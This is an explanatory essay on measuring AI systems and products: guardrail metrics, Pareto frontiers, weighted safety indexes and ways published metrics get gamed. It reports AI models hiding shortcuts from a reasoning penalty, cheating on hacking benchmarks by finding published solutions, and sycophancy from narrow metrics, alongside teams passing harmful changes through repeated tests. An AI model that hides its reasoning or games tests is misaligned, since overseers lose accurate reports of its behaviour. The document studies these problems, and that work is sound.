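All four guardrails in the live test measured use or sales: watch time, sales through live streams, total sales on the platform and total orders. None would detect a misleading product description unless customers reacted by watching or buying less. The agent went through five versions in eight days, so even a strong reaction might have come too late for the guardrails to detect it.

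The fifth version raised the value of sales in the target area by 4.8%. Jiang and colleagues also report "positive gains across all guardrail metrics", but the confidence intervals for all four of those metrics include zero.

| Guardrail | Estimated change | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Watch time | +0.08% | −0.08% to +0.23% |
| Live-stream sales | +0.81% | −0.43% to +2.05% |
| Total platform sales | +0.19% | −0.38% to +0.76% |
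| Total platform orders | +0.29% | −0.01% to +0.59% |

A non-inferiority test describes these results more fairly. All four guardrails would pass with a margin of 0.5%, because no interval extends below −0.43%. The experiment is decent evidence that the change did no large short-term damage to Kuaishou's other business. It isn't evidence that the guardrails improved, and it doesn't show whether customers were better off.

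### When a guardrail becomes a target

Goodhart's law applies to guardrails too, because a team that can't launch until a guardrail passes has a reason to make it pass. The shop could reduce complaints by making its assistant more honest, or by moving the complaint form to a page that fewer people find. If the new assistant misleads twice as many customers but moving the form halves the share of them who complain, the number of complaints stays at 16.

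Something similar can happen in training. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google described a run in which its penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. The model then discussed fewer shortcuts openly, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose.

A team can also get a harmful change past a guardrail without hiding anything, by testing it repeatedly. An assistant that doubles complaints has about a 36% chance of passing the shop's ordinary two-sided test for harm. If the team makes three cosmetic revisions and tests each one, the chance that at least one passes is about 74%. *Neutral Is Not Free* calls this the "Safe" winner's curse and suggests, as future work, correcting for it with a statistical method that pulls noisy results towards what similar changes have usually done. Meanwhile, the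 shop could record every attempt and retest any version that passes on new visitors. A harmful assistant would pass both tests only about 13% of the time.

Someone other than the product team should choose the guardrails and margins. *Neutral Is Not Free* recommends a central board, and Spotify makes some guardrails compulsory for all teams working on the same part of its app, so that a team can't leave out an inconvenient one. In 2025, 58 teams ran 520 experiments on Spotify's mobile home screen under these rules. The shop could also add a check that launches don't depend on, such as an occasional audit of randomly chosen chats. If complaints fell while false claims in the audit rose, it would know that the guardrail had stopped working.

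In *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter*, the economist Daron Acemoglu (2026) blames cheating and sycophancy in AI systems on training that relentlessly optimises imperfect metrics, such as user approval and the share of tasks completed. AI companies repeatedly retrain one general model for different tasks, and Acemoglu suspects that each round can distort the model's behaviour elsewhere, though he accepts that nobody can know this for sure. He proposes confining models to clearly defined areas, such as legal work, and judging them by simpler metrics that are harder to game.

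The shop's conversion rate causes trouble because the assistant's job is broad and the metric covers little of it. Simplicity alone wouldn't help, since conversion rate is already about as simple as a metric can be. If the assistant only answered factual questions from the product database, the shop could judge it by the share of answers that were correct and complete. That metric would cover most of the job, and inventing a warranty would lower the score. But the shop would lose whatever the assistant had gained by recommending products and persuading people to buy them. Acemoglu offers an argument, not an experiment, so how much a company would give up by narrowing the task is unknown.

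## Reporting several qualities instead of one score

The shop's managers, its customers and a regulator could look at the same A/B test and reasonably disagree about whether to launch, because they care about sales, honesty and fairness to different degrees. If the decision is based on one overall score, it follows the priorities of whoever chose the weights. If a report gives each quality separately, readers can apply their own weights, though they may look only at the figures they are familiar with.

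### Four assistants and three measures

Suppose the shop compares its new assistant, P, with the old one and two alternatives, Q and R. Assume at first that the shop knows the true rates. The last column is the difference in conversion rate between first-language and second-language visitors.

| Assistant | Conversion rate | Serious complaints per 10,000 visitors | Gap between groups, percentage points |
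|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 4.0% | 1.0 | 0 |
| P | 4.2% | 1.25 | 1.0 |
| Q | 4.1% | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| R | 4.05% | 1.1 | 0.2 |

Q sells more than R, draws fewer complaints and has a smaller gap, so the shop can rule out R without deciding what a complaint is worth. The other three assistants form the Pareto frontier. P sells the most, the old assistant has no gap, and Q sells more than the old assistant but has a small gap.

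The frontier depends on which measures the table includes. Suppose first-language visitors, who make up four fifths of the total, buy more often with Q than second-language visitors do. Q's overall rate of 4.1% and gap of 0.1 points then mean that 4.12% of first-language visitors and 4.02% of second-language visitors buy. Both rates are higher than with the old assistant. If the table listed these two rates instead of the gap, Q would match or beat the old assistant on every measure, and the old assistant would drop off the frontier. But with P, the second-language rate falls to 3.4%. A gap can widen because one group's rate falls or because both rates rise unequally, so a report should give each group's result.

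### How the winner depends on the weights

Suppose someone wants a single score anyway. They count each extra tenth of a point of conversion as 1 and subtract *w* times the gap. Relative to the old assistant, which scores 0, P scores 2 − *w* and Q scores 1 − 0.1*w*. P therefore leads Q only while

2 − *w* > 1 − 0.1*w*, or *w* < 1/0.9 ≈ 1.1

| Weight on the gap, *w* | Assistant with the highest score |
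|---|---|
| Below about 1.1 | P |
| About 1.1 to 10 | Q |
| Above 10 | Old |

P scores higher than Q when *w* is 1 (1.0 to 0.9), but lower when *w* is 1.2 (0.80 to 0.88). A reader who saw only the first result would not know that a small change in *w* reverses the ranking.

Counting complaints makes P's lead even more fragile. At the shop's earlier prices of $20 per sale and $500 per complaint, a tenth of a point of conversion is worth $200 for every 10,000 visitors. P's extra quarter of a complaint costs $125, which lowers its score by 0.625. P therefore leads Q only while *w* is below about 0.4.

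Anyone who publishes a composite score can add this kind of sensitivity analysis with very little extra work. The analysis can also reveal agreement. For example, Q wins across a wide range of weights, so two managers who disagree about how much the gap matters might both choose it.

A weighted sum can also fail to select a sensible compromise, whatever the weights. A fifth assistant might have a conversion rate of 4.14%, 1.15 complaints and a gap of 0.5 points. It is on the frontier because it sells more than Q and does better than P on the other two measures. But if complaints have no weight, it beats Q only if *w* is below 1 and beats P only if *w* is above 1.2, so it can't beat both. Giving complaints some weight doesn't change this. A shop that capped the gap at half a point and then maximised sales would choose it.

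### What belongs in the report

In practice the shop has estimates, not true rates. A report on P could start like this.

| Measure | Old | P | Absolute change (95% interval) | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversion, all visitors | 4.0% | 4.2% | +0.20 points (0.06 to 0.34) | +5% |
| Conversion, first-language | 4.0% | 4.4% | +0.40 points (0.24 to 0.56) | +10% |
| Conversion, second-language | 4.0% | 3.4% | −0.60 points (−0.89 to −0.31) | −15% |
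| Complaints per 10,000 | 1.0 | 1.25 | +0.25 (−0.5 to +1.0) | +25% |

The same change can look large in relative terms and small in absolute terms. A 25% rise in complaints is one extra complaint for every 40,000 visitors, and a 5% rise in sales is one extra sale for every 500. If the product team wrote that P brings "5% more sales and only 0.25 more complaints per 10,000", both figures would be accurate, but giving the gain as a relative change and the harm as an absolute one would make the harm look smaller by comparison. Reporting both kinds of change for every measure avoids this problem.

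The intervals matter most for complaints. The data are consistent with anything from half as many complaints to twice as many, so the shop shouldn't present the 25% rise as a finding.

The report should also list what the shop didn't measure, including the share of chats with a false claim, whether buyers later regretted their purchase, and the effect on honest sellers. The shop did count complaints, but 20 are too few to compare the two language groups.

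The shop couldn't tell from figures alone why second-language visitors bought less. Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, recommend using a varied set of metrics without combining them into one score, adding qualitative accounts, and involving the people a system affects most. They cite the data scientist Chris Wiggins, who argues that nobody can choose all the necessary metrics in advance because nobody can foresee everything users will experience. A few interviews with second-language customers would probably have uncovered the problem with idioms. Reading the 20 complaints would take an hour, and if eight of them mentioned the same jacket, the shop would know what to fix.

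### From model cards to public trackers

AI researchers have tried to report more than one number. In 2019 Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, short documents that describe a model's intended uses and limits and give its results for different groups of people. Thomas and Uminsky see them as a response to the usual practice of reporting a model's performance on one dataset and little else. In 2022 Stanford's HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models) tested models on a common set of tasks and reported accuracy alongside qualities such as fairness, toxicity and robustness to small changes in wording. Stanford later added HELM Safety and HELM AIR, the second of which tests models against categories of risk from government regulations and company policies.

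Results by group remain important. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes a Slovenian common-sense test on which several leading models lost close to half their accuracy when the questions were in a regional dialect. A score based only on standard Slovenian would not have shown this drop.

Developers now publish system cards with their major models. These are much longer than the original model cards and cover capabilities, safety tests and known problems. But the developer usually chooses the tests, and reporting each result separately isn't enough if the results are misleading. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) cites the Claude Opus 4.6 system card, in which Anthropic reported pass rates near 100% on a set of hacking exercises without checking for cheating.

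Kouremetis gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 attempts. Under the ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of tasks on average, but some of those passes involved cheating, such as finding a published solution online. Without the cheating, the pass rate was 26.1%. Some models' scores were up to five times too high. Strict warnings greatly reduced cheating but didn't end it, and four models cheated more under some warnings. Evaluators should therefore report both pass rates, because readers can't work out one from the other.

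Outsiders can find such problems if evaluators publish enough detail. NIST, the US standards agency, recommends that evaluators share how they set up their tests and searched the records for cheating, along with sample data where possible. When people discovered a loophole in the coding test SWE-bench, they could use its published logs to see how much the loophole had affected the rankings.

Independent organisations also run their own tests. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public website, covers 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. Its front page gives no overall score. These are the three results it displays for some models from November 2026 (lower is better).

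| Model | Chemical weapons safeguards broken | Biological weapons safeguards broken | Cheating on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

Nobody needs weights to rank these models, because each one beats the next on all three measures. But the site doesn't have every result for every model. It had tested 54 models on the chemical and biological safeguards and 20 on cheating. For another model, Gemini 4 Hydrogen, the front page shows cheating (18.6%), sycophancy (17.0%) and dark patterns (30.7%) instead. Sycophancy and dark patterns would matter more to the shop than weapons would, so it would have to open the full reports to compare models on them.

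### Indexes that still publish one score

Several prominent indexes still combine their results into one score. The Risk Index on the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) dashboard ranks models by their average score on six tests of dangerous behaviour, according to CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter #66*. Lower scores are safer. A model that scores 20 on all six tests ties with one that scores 10 on five of them and 70 on the sixth, although most people would want to know which of the two they were using.

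The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies, not models. Seven experts read the evidence on 37 indicators in six areas and gave each company a grade for each area they assessed. Each expert decided how much weight to give the indicators within an area. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each area, then averaged the six areas with equal weight. Anthropic came first with 2.66 out of 4.3. It led five of the six areas, so most reasonable weightings of the areas would also put it first.

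In the middle of the table the weights matter more. The grades below omit existential safety, where all four companies got an F.

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D− | C− | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | C− | D− | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | C− | D− | D− | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | D− | F | D | F | D |

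A shop choosing a supplier might care most about current harms, where Meta did worse than the two companies ranked just below it. Someone who cared only about risk assessment and safety frameworks would put xAI above both Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. Alibaba Cloud's letter grades equal or beat Z.ai's in every area, yet it ranks one place lower. Rounding of the letter grades probably explains this, but a 0.01 difference in score is too small to justify ranking one above the other. The institute keeps each expert's grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the experts disagreed.

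The institute acknowledges that it relies mainly on public information for its index and has to assume that companies' official reports are truthful. It also advises treating the benchmark results as a floor, because they don't cover harms such as psychosis linked to chatbots.

Capability indexes raise the same questions about weights. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives knowledge work, coding, science and general ability a quarter of the overall score each. According to November 2026 figures in Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index*, one test of factual knowledge in the general category contributes 10% of the whole index for accuracy and 5% for avoiding made-up answers. A model that became 10 points more accurate but 20 points worse at avoiding made-up answers would therefore keep the same overall score. That would be a bad trade for a shop worried about invented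 warranties. Because Artificial Analysis publishes its weights, the shop can recalculate the score using its own weights.

Raschka also warns that scores from different versions of the index aren't directly comparable, because the tests may have changed as well as the models.

Artificial Analysis also tailors some indexes to particular professions. Its *Capability Indexes Methodology* weights each skill by how often the profession's tasks require it. These weights are a sensible guide to everyday usefulness but a poor guide to safety, because a mistake on a rare task can do the most damage.

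A composite can at least make it harder for a strong result to cover up a weak one. HiveTrace, which ranks content filters, combines the share of safe content a filter lets through, *a*, with the share of harmful content it catches, *b*, using their harmonic mean:

2*ab* / (*a* + *b*)

A filter that passes 99% of safe content but catches only 40% of harmful content has an ordinary average of 69.5%, which beats a filter with 68% on both. Its harmonic mean is only 57%, which puts it below the second filter. The harmonic mean is a better score, but a reader who sees only the 57% still doesn't know whether the filter blocks too much or too little.

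### Whether people use the extra numbers

A detailed report does little good if its readers look at only one line. Companies began to face this problem in the 1990s with the balanced scorecard, which places measures of customers, internal processes and learning beside financial results. In 2000, Lipe and Salterio's *The Balanced Scorecard* reported an experiment on how people read these scorecards.

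Taylor (2004) summarises an experiment in which 58 MBA students evaluated the managers of two divisions of a clothing company after receiving each division's strategy, targets and results. Some measures were common to both divisions, and others were unique to one because they reflected its own strategy. The researchers varied how well the divisions did on each kind. Students gave better ratings when results on the common measures were good, but good results on the unique measures had no similar effect.

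Some preference for common measures is reasonable because they allow direct comparison. Ignoring the unique measures is harder to defend, since a division chooses them to track what matters most to its strategy. In the shop, every product test reports conversion, but only the assistant's tests would report false claims about warranties. A manager who reviews dozens of launches may therefore look only at conversion.

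Later studies suggest that presentation affects which measures evaluators use. *The Balanced Scorecard* (Banker, Chang and Pizzini) confirmed the original result but found that evaluators who had information about how measures were linked to strategy relied more on the linked measures than on common ones. Without that information, they relied more on the common ones. *Using the Balanced Scorecard* (Gagne, Hollister and Tully, 2006) found that people used both kinds of measure, so the bias isn't inevitable. The shop could explain in a sentence why each measure is there, and include false claims and results by language group in every test report so that they become common measures too.

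These experiments concern ratings of managers, and nobody's bonus depended on the division's results. Tying pay to a measure can encourage surrogation, the habit of treating the measure as if it were the goal. *Lost in Translation* (Choi, Hecht and Tayler, 2012) found in two experiments that people were most prone to surrogation when their pay depended on a single measure of a strategy, and less prone when it depended on several. If the shop's product managers earn a bonus for conversion alone, they may come to regard conversion as good service, and a fuller report will have to overcome that belief as well as their financial interest.

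Basing pay on several measures is therefore worth trying. Thomas and Uminsky give the example of the law firm Clifford Chance, which stopped basing bonuses only on billed hours and adopted seven criteria, including quality of work and mentoring. But in the economic model in *Misaligned Agents* (2026), the best contract puts more weight on whatever the company can measure well. For the shop that would be conversion, so complaints may have little effect on anyone's pay. That makes it more important that the people who decide on launches see complaints separately.

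### Improving a published safety score without reducing harm

Publishing a safety measure gives companies a reason to improve their score, but they may do so without making anyone safer. Thomas and Uminsky describe how English hospitals responded to targets for emergency department waiting times in the 2000s. Some cancelled planned operations to free up staff, kept patients queueing in ambulances, or put stretchers in corridors and called them beds. According to official figures, 90% of patients were seen within four hours, but only 69% of patients surveyed said they had been.

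Online platforms may soon have similar incentives. The British regulator Ofcom has proposed that platforms collect safety metrics when they test recommendation systems. *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) examines one way to cheat on such a metric, which is to replace harmful content with a version that means the same but gets a lower score.

The shop could do this too. Suppose a regulator's software scores each of the assistant's claims from 0 (harmless) to 1 (seriously misleading). It gives 0.9 to a false statement that a jacket is waterproof, but only 0.1 to a promise that the wearer will stay dry in a storm. The assistant would lower its score by switching to the promise, but it would mislead just as many people.

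To fix this, Burnat and Davidson group all versions that mean the same thing and give each one the highest score in its group. Both claims about the jacket then score 0.9, so the shop gains nothing by rewording. They call this a semantic envelope and prove that it is the smallest increase in scores that gives every version in a group the same score without lowering any.

The test used an invented catalogue of four harmless items and three harmful ones, each harmful item in an original and a disguised version. The simulated platform chose what to show to maximise its own benefit, such as engagement, while keeping its average harm score at or below 0.20. With ordinary scoring, it could show only disguised harmful content and still pass, with a score of 0.15.

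With the envelope, only 7.4% of what the platform showed was harmful. The harmful item it preferred now scored 0.95 and the most engaging harmless item scored 0.14, so a larger share of the harmful item would have raised the average score above 0.20. The platform's benefit fell by 18%, which is why it would prefer the ordinary metric.

The envelope also allows a regulator to turn a score into a guarantee, which Burnat and Davidson call a certificate:

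true share of harmful content ≤ *M*/*α* + *η*

Here *M* is the platform's average score with the envelope, *α* is the lowest score of any harmful group, and *η* is an upper limit on the error from wrong labels or groupings. In the invented catalogue, *α* was 0.85 and there were no labelling errors, so a score of 0.20 guaranteed that at most 0.20/0.85, or 23.5%, of the content was harmful. The guarantee holds whatever the platform is trying to maximise.

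The guarantee weakens quickly when the measurements are poor. With *α* at 0.90 and *η* at 0.18, the ceiling is about 40%. If the software barely recognises any version of one harmful claim, so that *α* is 0.05, the ceiling is 400%, which guarantees nothing. The regulator also needs *η* to limit the error for each version separately, not the average error. If people have mislabelled one harmful version in a hundred as harmless, the platform can show that version to everybody.

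The certificate also assumes that the regulator fixes and publishes the groups in advance, and that the platform can't lobby to change them and chooses only from the listed versions. The last assumption is a serious limitation for the shop, because a language model can produce a new wording for every customer. The guarantee would extend to new wordings only if the regulator could place each one in the right group.

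All the numerical tests used invented scores, including one that took its groups from a real collection of hate speech examples. Burnat and Davidson propose a procedure for checking labels in a real audit but haven't carried it out. Their proofs show that the envelope blocks this particular trick, but they don't show how often platforms would use the trick.

### Choosing the measures before the results

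A sceptic can object that a company with 20 measures will always find a few that improved and put them in the headline. This is a good argument against letting the company choose what to report after it sees the results. A single score with weights fixed beforehand would leave less room for such selection, but a company can get the same protection by deciding beforehand which measures it will report.

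Before its test starts, the shop can write down what it will measure, which groups it will compare, and how large a loss it will accept in each. It then reports every result, including the unfavourable ones. Suppose it decides that second-language conversion mustn't fall by more than 0.2 points. P clearly fails, because even the smallest fall in the interval is 0.31 points. The product team can still mention P's higher sales, but it must also report the failure.

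Thresholds provide little protection if a company can change them when they become inconvenient. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their AI approached certain danger limits. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that many companies' safety commitments were too vague for outsiders to tell whether the companies had kept them. The companies' overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%, but a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%. Even the top scorer could improve by adopting its rivals' practices, but it would need the separate results for each criterion to know which ones.

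A fixed list also shouldn't stop anyone from reporting unexpected findings. The staff who felt that ChatGPT's 2025 update was slightly off had noticed something that OpenAI's planned tests didn't cover. The shop can report such findings under their own heading, say that it wasn't looking for them, and add a suitable measure to the next test. The Future of Life Institute updates its index in a similar way. Its July 2026 edition kept 35 indicators from the previous one, which allows comparisons over time, and added two that cover major safety incidents and military use.

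The shop could give a dated copy of its list to someone outside the product team before the first visitor arrives, then publish that copy beside the results so readers can see whether the list changed.
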